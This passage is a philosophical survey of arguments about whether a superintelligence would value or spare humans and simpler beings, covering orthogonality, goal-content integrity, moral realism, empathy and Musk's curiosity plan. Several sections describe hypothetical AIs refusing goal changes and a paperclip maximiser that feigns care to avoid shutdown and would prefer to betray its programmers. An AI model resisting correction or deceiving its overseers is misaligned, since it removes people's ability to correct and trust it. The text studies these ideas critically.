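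Even a virtuous superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its actions in order to plan, so it already has the ability to answer an Oracle's questions. Someone might object that a wise Oracle would refuse to answer once it saw what the questions were for, but they would have to explain why the ability to answer would disappear if it were connected to a different goal. A very good engine doesn't limit a car to driving to hospitals, and being good at prediction doesn't seem to limit a system to good goals either.

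Armstrong claims to have made the thesis more likely for machines people could build, but not to have proved it. For those machines he makes a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what an agent's goals could be. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* finds his wording ambiguous. A reader could easily take that phrase to mean that intelligence is no guide to the goals a machine will probably have, a claim his arguments don't support.

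### Why an agent would keep its goal

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a superintelligence that started out wanting something pointless would grow out of it. They explain why in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their book about superintelligence. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone suggests that it redesign itself to care about happiness, because then it could be happy.

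The AI foresees that if it changed its goal, it would be happy and would never want to change back, but it would also spend some resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes. Suppose it expects to make a trillion cubes if it keeps its present goal and 900 billion if it changes. It has to decide using its present goal, and by that goal 900 billion is worse than a trillion, so it declines to change.

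Yudkowsky and Soares ask the reader to imagine the same offer in reverse. An alien has a pill that would make you care about titanium cubes above everything else. After taking it, you would be glad you had and would beg not to be changed back. Hardly anyone would think this a good reason to take the pill.

Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, so it has an instrumental reason to protect them. The reasoning applies only to final goals, so the cube-maker would drop a plan to mine titanium on the Moon if it found a better mine elsewhere.

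The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see past its narrow goal and work out that preserving ecosystems is a better one. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason had never been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later admitted that this answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind.

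The cube example supports the fixed-goal claim only if the agent has a definite goal, can foresee what a change would do, and can control whether it happens. An engineer might retrain a machine that couldn't prevent it. An agent that didn't know exactly what it wanted might protect its goals less, and Bostrom suggests that this is often why people let their values drift. He also notes that an agent could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate, and would then welcome that change.

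*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum post, accepts that very strange minds are possible. It objects that people who use the paperclip maximiser as an example tacitly assume a "dumb target" would survive open-ended reflection in the systems people actually build. The titanium cubes story can't settle this, because its target is perfectly clear from the beginning.

Goal preservation would also apply to kindness. A superintelligence that started out caring about ants would foresee that it would do less for them if it stopped caring, so it would have a reason to refuse the change. This makes a superintelligence's initial goals very important, whether or not they are kind.

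### Whether a general intelligence would question its goals

Müller and Cannon object that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they check whether using one sense throughout would repair it.

Müller and Cannon first take "intelligence" to mean general intelligence. People reflect on their goals, sometimes revise them, and sometimes act on the revised version. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing. A superintelligence that far exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to wonder about its goals too. Müller and Cannon see only four ways it could keep acting on its original goals. It could be unable to reflect on them, be able to but not do so, reflect but never revise them, or revise them but not act on the result. They find all four hard to believe of a mind that is supposedly like ours but better.

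Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. To become a danger to anyone, a chess program would have to consider things outside the game, such as its need for electricity. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may even decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think a machine with the general's breadth of view should also be able to question its own goal.

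Häggström rules out two of the four possibilities. A superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, or it wouldn't be a superintelligence. It must also act on any goals it revises, because he defines a machine's goal as whatever it acts towards. He leaves open how often it would reflect, which he thinks might depend on how people design it. The argument then depends almost entirely on the remaining possibility, that it would reflect but hardly ever change its mind, for the same reason that the cube-maker turns down happiness. He also doubts that there are two kinds of intelligence, since he can't think of a mental ability that wouldn't serve some goal.

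I think the example of the general supports Häggström more than it supports Müller and Cannon. The general gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so her wider view has changed her methods but not her goal. A chess machine that began to take power stations into account would likewise be changing only its methods.

However, Häggström assumes that a machine would have one clear goal that all its thinking served. People aren't much like that. He regards their flexibility as a kind of confusion about what they want, and suggests that the nearest human equivalent to a maximiser is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But general intelligence may usually be flexible when nobody has installed a single goal at the start. Müller and Cannon's objection therefore does little to weaken the possibility claim, which they don't deny, but it is a good reason not to treat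 the cube-maker as a typical superintelligence.

### When changing goals pays

Häggström had already helped find some exceptions to goal preservation. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis from a weak one. In the strong version, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal in every environment, while in the weak version this is true in at least one environment. The paper offers counterexamples only to the strong version.

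Their simplest case is a game between a machine and a woman called Alice, who can be nice or mean to it. Suppose the machine is a paperclip maximiser that gains 10 paperclips if Alice is nice, and that the reward it would like to promise her would use up 1 of them. Once she has been nice, the machine ends up with 9 paperclips if it keeps its promise and 10 if it doesn't, so it won't keep it. Alice can see this coming, so she is mean and the machine gets nothing. But if the machine could visibly rewrite its goals so that it cared more about keeping a promise than about gaining a paperclip, Alice would believe the promise and the machine would get 9 paperclips. That is better than 0 by its original goal, so it rewrites itself.

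For this to work, the machine has to care how others will treat it, they have to be able to see its goals at least partly, and it has to expect that changing its goals will serve the old ones. Miller and colleagues imagine this happening on a larger scale. A paperclip maximiser of roughly human ability fears that its programmers will switch it off. To win their trust, it gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later it divides the weight equally among paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

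In this story, one of the more hopeful ones about a paperclip maximiser, the machine adopts people's interests because they can switch it off, not because it understands them. Fox's earlier distinction between "instrumental" and "axiomatic" benevolence seemed to leave weak creatures with nothing to bargain with. Miller and colleagues show how a machine could turn instrumental benevolence into axiomatic benevolence while it was still weak, and then keep it. Ants never had the opportunity to influence humans in this way. Even in the story, the machine would have preferred to fool its programmers and betray them later. Miller and colleagues also say that the full thesis applies to a machine that is by far the most powerful agent around, because it needn't care how others treat it.

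Häggström gives another example in his reply to Müller and Cannon. A more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the same goal. In return, it offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's highest mountain, Kebnekaise. The maximiser agrees because it calculates that this will lead to more paperclips. It changes its goal only because doing so serves the old one, as one would expect from the argument for goal preservation.

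### Goals that are hard to separate from beliefs

In all these examples, a mind's goal is separate from its beliefs, and the mind can inspect, keep or replace it. Taylor doubts that minds divide up so neatly. She rejects two extreme views. The first, which she calls the Diagonality Thesis, is that final goals tend to converge on a single point as intelligence increases. The second, which she takes from Yudkowsky, is that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing the goal itself. (She calls this "Strong Orthogonality", but it differs from the strong version that Miller and colleagues discuss.) Taylor thinks that more intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making all agents agree, and calls this obliqueness.

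One of Taylor's arguments is that different mixtures of belief and desire can produce the same behaviour. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain and that getting wet would lose them 10 units of comfort. Another thinks the chance is 10 per cent and that getting wet would lose them 50. The expected loss from going without an umbrella is 5 units for each, so both take one. If beliefs change with intelligence, and nobody can say for certain where beliefs end and values begin, it is harder to insist that values stay the same. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments, and it does seem to show more about what an observer can infer than about what is happening inside the agent.

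Another argument is that an agent's intelligence affects how consistent its goals are. A person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will keep paying a little to swap one for the next, and a trader could take all their money this way. A very intelligent agent would tend to get rid of such loops, while a simple agent can't check all its preferences against one another because the calculation is too large. This link between intelligence and consistency counts against Yudkowsky's strong version, but more consistent goals needn't be kinder, since an agent could be perfectly consistent in pursuing paperclips.

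Taylor's point about concepts is more troubling for the simple picture. A goal depends on some idea of what the world contains, and learning can change that idea. For example, a priest's final goal might be to help the sun on its daily journey across the sky. When he learns that the Earth turns, he finds there is no journey to help with. He might protect the Earth's rotation, keep up the ritual, or look for something else to care about, and his old goal doesn't determine which. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for carrying a goal over from an old picture of the world to a new one. She suspects that "paperclip" is a natural category for a mind at about the human level but a less natural one for a mind far above it.

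Taylor finds a mathematical model of this in logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by running a betting market among computer programs. Some statements can't be proved or disproved, so the market could settle on different probabilities for them. Those probabilities still shift over time to fit the others the algorithm assigns. She thinks values in an intelligent mind behave in roughly the same way, in that they can change over time but need not converge.

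If Taylor is right, the fixed-goal claim is false as a general rule, and learning can do more than supply new means to old ends. This helps the reassuring argument, which depends on learning being able to change what a mind wants. But she doesn't say that the change will be for the better, and she explicitly denies that her view makes superintelligences necessarily good. Her "very" rough guess is that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees away from full convergence, though she adds that she isn't sure what question this is the answer to.

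The researcher Wei Dai replied in a comment on the essay that if superintelligences could end up with different values, and humans could accept only some of them, it still matters just as much which values a machine gets. Similarly, a mind whose goals changed as it learned might start caring about ants, or stop caring about them.

### Whether a mind needs values to think at all

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives another argument against separating intelligence from values. He starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant when almost anything might be. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10<sup>2000</sup>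 possible versions. The problem is even harder in the real world, where there is no list of possible actions to choose from.

No mind can model everything and score every outcome. Heylighen argues that animals cope because their values direct their attention before any calculation starts. By "values" he means systematic preferences of any kind, including the dislike of bitterness that makes an animal spit out a berry. An agent that tried to build a neutral model of everything before asking what it wanted would never finish the model.

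Language models get round the problem, he says, by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible. Human writers have already left out most of what is irrelevant, and most of what is monstrous as well, so the models pick up human values along with human knowledge. Asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, a model will look into machinery and materials. Heylighen thinks there is no chance that it will suggest feeding people into the factory, even if it knows a way of making paperclips from living tissue. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to such systems. (He has a separate argument that they lack the drives of living things.)

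Heylighen argues convincingly against a mind that scores every possibility, but the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal doesn't require such a mind. Chess programs don't examine 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences either. The strong ones rely on learned or hand-written judgements about which positions look promising, and they beat every human. These judgements are values in his broad sense, and they all serve the goal of winning.

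Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work for one sort of problem but not in the open world, where an agent needs many different values to keep one another in check. He may be right that an agent obsessed with one goal would make a poor general intelligence. Even then, the many values needn't include concern for anyone else. The bat in one of his own examples uses echolocation to distinguish obstacles, empty space and insects. It has solved its frame problem very well, and insects are relevant to it because it can eat them. Another of his examples is a bacterium that swims towards food and away from poison. So a mind may need values to think, as Heylighen says, but they needn't be kind ones, and the possibility claim still holds.

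His argument is much stronger against the no-correlation claim. If engineers make their most capable systems by training them on human writing, those systems will learn a great deal about human values as they become capable, so it would be odd to expect their goals to resemble a random draw from all possible goals. The practical claim also becomes harder to defend. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a forum post that summarises another critic's argument, describes a trade-off in which completely separating goals from general ability would take a prohibitive amount of resources. Engineers who could build a mind with any goal might need far fewer resources to build one whose abilities and goals developed together.

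But a system can learn about values without adopting them, and Heylighen moves rather quickly from one to the other. Crime novels are full of plans for murder and theft, though he thinks it highly unlikely that the texts would include any. A system that has learned to continue any kind of text can presumably continue the murderer's part as well as the detective's. He accepts that engineers need to add guardrails and that users may get round them. He also accepts that a system under strong pressure to maximise a score may exploit loopholes, and he sensibly advises against building systems that way, but companies don't have to follow his advice.

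Relying on what people find plausible also has a problem. A superintelligence would be valuable largely because it could find options nobody had thought of, and human writing offers no ready-made judgments about which of those options are monstrous.

Even if a language model did take on the values in its training text, it might not be very gentle with simpler beings. Human writing about ants, for example, includes many instructions for getting rid of them.

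## Whether understanding others gives a reason to care about them

Someone who finds out how battery hens live may stop buying the eggs. They would probably explain that they had learned that the hens suffer and that suffering is bad. If a superintelligence could learn the same thing, it wouldn't need its makers to give it a kind goal. It would discover that it ought not to hurt simpler beings, much as it might discover how their cells work, and it would act on that discovery.

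For this to happen, what a mind learns has to limit what it can want. As Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, points out, anyone who rejects the orthogonality thesis has to hold that moral knowledge and reasoning constrain final goals. The argument gets that constraint from three premises:

- Some moral claims, such as that suffering is bad, are true independently of what anyone wants or believes. This is moral realism.
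- Intelligence is enough to discover these truths.
- Whoever sincerely judges an act to be right is thereby at least somewhat moved to do it. Philosophers call this motivational internalism.

If moral realism is false, a superintelligence has no moral truths to discover. It could know that a hen is in pain, that the hen wants the pain to stop and that most people disapprove, and it would make no mistake by not caring. It might still care, but only because of goals it already had.

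If there are moral truths but intelligence isn't enough to find them, a superintelligence might miss them, just as a colour-blind physicist could know everything about wavelengths and still not see colour. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that objective values would be very strange, and that people would need a special faculty to perceive them. He took this as a reason to doubt that such values exist. A moral realist who accepts the special faculty has to explain why engineers trying to build an excellent planner would also end up giving it that faculty.

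If internalism is false, a superintelligence might understand ethics better than any human and still cover the world's farmland with solar panels. Even if internalism is true, a moral judgment is only guaranteed to bring some motivation. A smoker who sincerely judges that he ought to stop may feel some desire to stop and still light another cigarette. So the argument works only if the moral motive is also strong enough to outweigh whatever else the superintelligence wants.

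*What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) traces the dispute to Hume and Kant. Unlike Humeans, Kantians think that learning more should change what rational beings want, and that their desires would ultimately converge. Suppose engineers build a machine that designs a more intelligent one, which designs another, and so on. If the Humeans are right, the first machine's goals could pass down the whole line, so the engineers would need to choose them well. If the Kantians are right, a later machine might reject the inherited goals as irrational. The engineers would then have less control over the outcome, though the new goals might be better than the ones they chose.

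Kant also thought that a fully rational being would be fully moral. But his idea of reason may already include moral sensitivity, and that kind of reason might not grow with skill at prediction and planning.

### Singer's escalator

Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, compares reasoning to an escalator that takes people further than they meant to go. He tells how the philosopher Thomas Hobbes opened a copy of Euclid at the forty-seventh theorem and swore that it was impossible. Hobbes then read the proof and the earlier proofs it relied on, until he had to accept the theorem. Similarly, the people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know that counting would lead to irrational numbers.

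Ethics might develop in the same way. Singer imagines an early human who takes nuts that others have gathered but won't let anyone take hers. When the others ask why the two cases are different, "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy them, so she has to offer a reason the whole group could accept, such as that the best warrior deserves a bigger share. She must then take a smaller share if her fighting gets worse. If she comes to accept that her interests don't matter more than her neighbours' just because they are hers, she will find it hard to explain why her group's interests should matter more than another group's.

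Singer thinks the only justifiable place to stop expanding moral concern is with all beings that can feel pleasure or pain. That includes most animals, though he is unsure about oysters. He thinks similar pains matter equally, but that people needn't treat a mouse and a human alike, since a mouse has no interest in getting an education.

This argument doesn't depend on moral realism. In 1981 Singer thought that moral laws existing independently of living beings were mysterious and unnecessary, though he later accepted objective moral truths. He argued that any rational being can see that its own interests are one set among many. He expected the standards of "rational, social beings" to tend towards impartiality, even in a remote galaxy.

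The word "social" is important here because the woman with the nuts has to justify herself only if she needs the group's acceptance. A superintelligence that needed nobody's acceptance might never start justifying itself, or might do so only to other superintelligences. Singer would reply that reasoning tends to extend beyond the situation that prompted it, but his own examples show that this can take a very long time. Plato, though highly intelligent, argued that Greeks at war should not enslave other Greeks or raze their houses, and should do these things only to non-Greeks.

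Singer also admits that reason can't produce action without some desire, and he suggests that people's discomfort at being inconsistent can serve as that desire. A superintelligence would have good reason to remove contradictions from its beliefs, because they would make its predictions less accurate. But selfishness doesn't have to involve a contradiction. As Singer says, someone can make self-interest their overriding principle and use moral arguments only to impress others, which is hypocritical but consistent.

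Singer's evidence from blood donation supports both sides. More than a million people a year gave blood in Britain without payment or any expectation of thanks from the patients. When researchers asked thousands of donors why they had started, fewer than 2 per cent gave reasons that sounded self-interested. So people make sacrifices for strangers who can't repay them. But 94 per cent of people in Britain didn't give blood, and he says many of them undoubtedly reasoned at least as well as some donors.

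In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Peter Singer noted a gap between what his students acknowledged they ought to do and what they did. A review of his work in *The New York Review of Books* describes the best-known case. Most people agree that they must rescue a child drowning in front of them but balk at giving away most of their income to save distant children, although Singer's principle seems to require both. Their reluctance might be selfishness, or it might indicate a flaw in the principle.

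### Pain on a future Tuesday

Parfit tried to show that people have reasons that don't depend on what they want. He imagined a man who doesn't mind the prospect of agony if it will come on a Tuesday. The man has no false beliefs. He knows that the pain will hurt and that he will feel it, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. If his preference is still irrational, then final goals can be irrational, as well as plans for achieving them. A superintelligence that ignored pain because it was an ant's or a human's might then be irrational too.

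But ignoring pain because it will come on a Tuesday seems more arbitrary than ignoring it because someone else will feel it. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought the distinction between one person and another "real and fundamental", and most people would agree. Parfit spent much of *Reasons and Persons*, which contains the Tuesday example, trying to weaken that distinction.

In 2009 the philosopher Sharon Street asked what it would be like to have such a preference. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) retells her story of Hortense, who books painful operations for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. She could hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan and try to escape. She seems more like two people fighting over a body than one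 person with an odd preference.

Street then imagined a creature that could have the preference without this conflict. Because of how it evolved, its psychology changes every seven days, so on Tuesdays it still feels pain but is as calm about it as the Buddha. Petersen accepts that this creature is coherent, but only because he thinks it has the more ordinary aim of avoiding distress. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Richard Chappell disputes Street's reading of Parfit's example and proposes another.

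The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and whose values are all coherent with one another. Parfit would say that this Caligula has a strong reason to stop, whether or not he can see it. Street thinks an agent's reasons come from its own values, so on her view he is making no mistake. She suggests that people resist this conclusion because they picture a human tyrant ignoring his human attachments, whereas a truly coherent Caligula would be as strange as an alien.

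Parfit and Street disagree about whether Caligula's behaviour is a failure of reason, but they could agree completely about what he would do next, so their disagreement makes little difference to his victims. Parfit's view is reassuring about a superintelligence only if a sufficiently intelligent Caligula would notice his mistake and care about it.

### Whether rational agents must respect one another

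Kantians try to base respect for others on something every agent has to accept, whatever it wants. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's version, from *Reason and Morality* (1978), because the computer scientist András Kornai used it as a starting point for thinking about machine morality. The argument runs roughly as follows. Anything that acts has some purpose that it considers worth pursuing. It can't pursue any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must claim a right to them. Its only basis for this claim is that it is an agent. Other agents have the same basis, so it must respect their freedom and well-being too. A paperclip maximiser that killed people would therefore contradict itself.

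The difficult step is from a need to a right. Each chess player needs to keep her king safe, but neither thinks the other has a duty not to attack it. The paperclip maximiser could likewise recognise that it needs electricity and do everything possible to protect its supply, without ever claiming that anyone ought to let it have some. It would then be claiming no right for itself that it could extend to others.

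If Gewirth's argument works, it protects only agents, and it isn't clear that an ant is an agent in the relevant sense. A bacterium almost certainly isn't. Kant thought that people have no duties directly to animals, and that cruelty to them is wrong because it makes people callous towards one another. So a Kantian superintelligence might respect humans, who can reason, and treat insects as building material. But it might also exclude humans. When people decide how much reasoning a being must do to deserve respect, they tend to set the standard just below their own level, and a superintelligence might do the same.

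Christine Korsgaard, a leading modern Kantian, has tried to extend Kant's ethics to animals. She argues that when people treat their own hunger and pain as mattering, they value themselves as animals and not only as reasoners, so they should treat the hunger and pain of other animals as mattering too. This is a more promising argument for sparing ants, if ants can feel. But it relies on experiences that humans share with other animals, so a machine that had never been hungry or hurt could ignore the pain of animals without being inconsistent.

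### Petersen's argument from coherence

Petersen tries to argue from intelligence to ethics without assuming that a machine must first discover moral truths. He starts with how hard it is to specify a goal. An engineer who wants a machine to maximise paperclips has to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, clips in a simulated world, and clips that exist when nobody is left to clip any paper. Nobody could answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out the rest of its final goal for itself.

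Petersen proposes that the machine could look for the version of its final goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, without treating any single belief or desire as beyond revision. This is his answer to a problem he calls "Hume's dilemma". If the machine used a standard to judge whether one version of its final goal was better than another, that standard would be its real final goal, but if it had no standard, any change would be arbitrary. People seem to revise their goals in a similar way. When Scrooge comes to value good company over money, most readers think he has learned something, not merely swapped one goal for another.

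A coherent agent also has to coordinate with its future selves, which Hortense fails to do. This is stranger for software, because a program can copy itself, split up or rewrite its own memory. Petersen argues that such a program would find no sharp line between a future self that carried on its goals and a descendant that did. It would also see that its predecessors, including the people who designed it, directed it towards their goals just as it directs its successors towards its own.

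So to work out its goal, the machine would consider what its designers were trying to achieve. They wanted paperclips for holding paper together, so it would make useful ones, and would presumably leave some people around to use them. Petersen also considers a mad scientist who designs the machine to turn everyone into paperclips, as revenge on her first boss. He answers that her goals developed out of other people's too, and that the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and those of the rest of humanity. It would therefore look for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, and Petersen thinks this search is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

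The step from the machine's goals back to its designers' goals is the least convincing. A woman may learn that her parents had her so that someone would take over the farm, but that doesn't settle whether she should become a farmer. The lack of a sharp line also doesn't mean that there is no difference. A hillside has no exact point where the hill ends and the valley begins, but people can still tell the top from the bottom. Similarly, a machine could give its own earlier instructions a lot of weight and the wishes of distant strangers almost none.

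In Petersen's account, reasoning over "all creatures' goals" depends on a chain that goes back through human designers, so it would include ants mainly because some humans care about them.

He also allows that if engineers could describe a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy, shape and size, the machine might have nothing left to work out, and people would "still be in serious trouble". He considers each step of his argument plausible but the whole argument much less so, and he gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences will automatically be highly ethical. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still calls it unclear how any intelligent system could learn its final values.

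### Knowing what is right and not caring

Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even in a world with objective moral facts, where every fully rational agent would grasp those facts and be moved to act on them. Like Parfit's man, a machine could plan superbly but lack some other ability that full rationality requires, and so never comprehend the facts fully enough to be motivated by them.

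In 2003, Nick Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He treated its motives as a separate matter that its designers would decide.

Armstrong notes that nobody expects the trigger of a cruise missile to block the explosion because people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently. Such a bomb could predict each death and state the best arguments against causing it, but the two sides disagree about whether it would still explode.

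Philosophers discuss a human version of the bomb, the amoralist, who knows that some acts are wrong and doesn't care. If amoralists are possible, motivational internalism is false. Internalists usually reply that an amoralist doesn't sincerely judge anything to be wrong and only knows what other people call wrong, just as an atheist can know which foods a religion forbids.

This reply may save internalism, but it doesn't support the argument that a superintelligence would be good. The amoralist may be highly intelligent and know all the relevant facts about pain, promises and consequences. If he still hasn't made a moral judgement, making one takes something besides intelligence, and a superintelligence might lack it too. If he has made one, it hasn't motivated him. The argument fails either way, unless the amoralist lacks some understanding that greater intelligence would supply.

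Understanding others might still give a superintelligence a reason to care about them. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Häggström treats moral realism as one of four challenges to the standard predictions about what a superintelligence would want. He judges these challenges "far from conclusive", but thinks they are a good reason to be humble about the predictions.

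### Two kinds of empathy

Most obviously, an amoralist might fail to grasp what other people feel. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another being feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. A con man who can tell that a widow is lonely, and knows which compliment will get her to give him money, has plenty of cognitive empathy. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shows a primitive form of affective empathy with hardly any understanding.

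Getting better at predicting people would give a superintelligence more cognitive empathy. The reassuring argument needs affective empathy, or something else that would make the superintelligence want to help. Even an emotional response to someone else's pain isn't always enough, because a sadist responds strongly to it and enjoys it.

Psychopathy seems to show that people can understand others without caring about them. If the usual description is accurate, people with strong psychopathic traits can read others well enough to charm and manipulate them but feel little when others are frightened or hurt.

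Psychopathy is a hard example because psychopathic people may not understand others as well as they appear to, and the evidence on this is mixed. Someone who has rarely been frightened might predict that a frightened person will run without really knowing what fear is like. A defender of the view that understanding others leads to caring about them can then say that fully understanding fear would bring concern, and that psychopaths don't fully understand it.

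This defence makes the argument harder to apply to machines. A superintelligence would have to know fear as the frightened being knows it, and Conitzer's comparison with the colour scientist suggests that intelligence alone may not give it that knowledge. The Oxford University Press essay, which takes the Kantian view seriously, also argues that a superintelligence could reliably benefit people only if it understood "from the inside" what it is like to have distressing experiences or goals that others can thwart.

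A superintelligence might get this inside knowledge by recreating a being's pain in part of its own mind. For Pearce, this might be enough to make it want the pain to stop. But it could end the recreation without helping the being, just as people who can't bear a charity's photographs often turn the page. It might also keep the recreation separate from the rest of its mind, so that the pain had very little influence there, much as Maia-2 can imitate a beginner without losing what it has learned about chess.

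Affective empathy is also a rather unreliable safeguard for simpler beings. Most people find it easier to feel for a seal pup than for an ant, partly because the pup has big eyes and cries. A superintelligence whose sympathy depended on resemblance might feel a great deal for other machines and very little for humans.

A being can also care without feeling much. A surgeon who wept over every patient would probably be a worse surgeon. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) treat compassion in an AI system as a disposition, which depends on what the system would do across a wide range of circumstances. A machine with no feelings could have such a disposition, so a superintelligence without affective empathy needn't behave like a psychopath. But the disposition would have to come from its design or training, and knowing more about what people feel wouldn't be enough.

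### Moral truths that don't favour humans

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence would discover what is right and want to do it more than anything else. People tend to assume that this would be good for them, which the Oxford University Press essay calls "illicitly anthropocentric" because they expect the superintelligence to discover roughly their own values. It might instead discover some cosmic purpose, or even a God, to which humans are irrelevant. A superintelligence that started out friendly might then reluctantly set people aside to pursue something more important.

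Familiar moral views can lead to similar results without any cosmic purpose. Suppose a mind should create as much happiness as possible, and the resources that keep one human comfortable could support a thousand equally happy digital minds. The superintelligence would then have a strong moral reason to replace the human. If the only moral truth is that suffering is bad, it doesn't follow that sufferers should go on living, because painlessly ending all life that can feel would also end all suffering.

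Even concern for human lives can require harming some humans. In an afterword from 2011, Singer discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger with a heavy backpack off a footbridge into its path. Most people say that pushing him would be wrong. Singer thinks a rational being would push him if there were no other way to save the five, because one death is better than five. An impartial superintelligence might face similar choices on a much larger scale and sacrifice some people to save more.

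The truth might also favour simpler beings over humans. Singer mentions Albert Schweitzer, a doctor and philosopher who thought all life was sacred, including plants. A superintelligence that agreed with Schweitzer would have a reason to protect even bacteria, and might notice that humans destroy many living things. Pearce's doubts about humanity's future come from the much less demanding view that only beings with experiences matter.

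A committed moral realist might accept all this and say that if the superintelligence is right, people should want it to act accordingly. But the reassuring argument began with a different hope, that a superintelligence would leave simpler beings alone.

According to the Oxford University Press essay, engineers who want a superintelligence to be reliably friendly might have to make it a rational agent that understands people from the inside, but such an agent might discover a purpose in which people don't matter. The engineers could then end up worse off than if they had never tried. The essay gives no estimate of how likely this is, and it could happen only if there were such a purpose to discover and discovering it could overturn the machine's original goals. Anyone who is counting on moral discovery to make an indifferent superintelligence kind has to assume that its goals can change in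 this way, and so has to consider that the change might be bad for people.

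## Whether curiosity would protect simpler beings

A superintelligence that found no moral truths and felt no sympathy might still spare people and ants because it wanted to see what they would do next. Expecting it to be curious assumes less than expecting it to be good, and a very intelligent mind could easily seem bound to be curious.

### Musk's argument

Musk based a plan for AI safety on this idea. In July 2023, discussing his new company xAI on Twitter, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) reports his reason, which was that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity". He thought that people were probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised the plan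 within days in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), which quotes another of Musk's reasons. Anyone who programs morality into a machine has to decide whose morality to use, and Musk hoped that curiosity would avoid that choice.

Musk gave a longer version of the argument in 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. This time he started from xAI's stated mission to understand the universe. He argued that a mind must exist and be curious to do that, and that a mind curious about everything would want to know where humanity is heading, so it would want humanity to continue. He said he likes Mars but finds it "kind of boring" next to Earth because it is mostly rocks. He didn't expect people to stay in control of machines vastly more intelligent than they are, and he said of his whole argument that "these things are only probabilities".

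Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, but they aren't helping chimpanzees to spread. Musk replied that humans could exterminate chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether a protected zone was the best that people could hope for, Musk said he thought that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would make a point of telling it to. By then he was relying on an instruction and hardly at all on curiosity.

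Patel also doubted that humans were the most interesting thing an AI could make out of their atoms. Musk answered that wiping out humanity would yield only a tiny number of extra robots, all identical, and would destroy the information about how humanity might develop. The point about the number of robots concerns how few resources it takes to keep people, which is a separate argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the rest in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, saying that an AI bored by identical robots could make them different from one another. If a mind wants as much of interest as it can get, people have to compare well with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy, not only with rocks. Mowshowitz added that if a mind wants to understand where humanity will go, the easiest answer to understand is "nowhere". Similarly, a historian who cared only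 about finishing an accurate history of a town would have an easier job if everyone moved away.

Musk has since put more weight on truth than on curiosity. 凤凰网's *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026) reports that he told Tesla owners in Texas in October 2026 that a superintelligence's first value should be to seek the truth as far as possible. He also worried that a superintelligence might retaliate if people had mistreated it for a long time. Truth-seeking does even less for simpler beings than curiosity does, because a mind can insist on accurate beliefs about ants without wanting to learn more about them. Patel had already pointed out that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, but few people would have wanted them to become more and more powerful.

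### Curiosity as compression progress

Whether a curious machine would keep people around depends on what it wants when it is curious. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) answers this precisely, with an agent that stores everything it has observed and keeps looking for shorter descriptions of it. Newton's law of gravity, for example, takes only a few symbols to write, but anyone who knows it can replace long tables of the positions of falling apples over time with a much shorter record.

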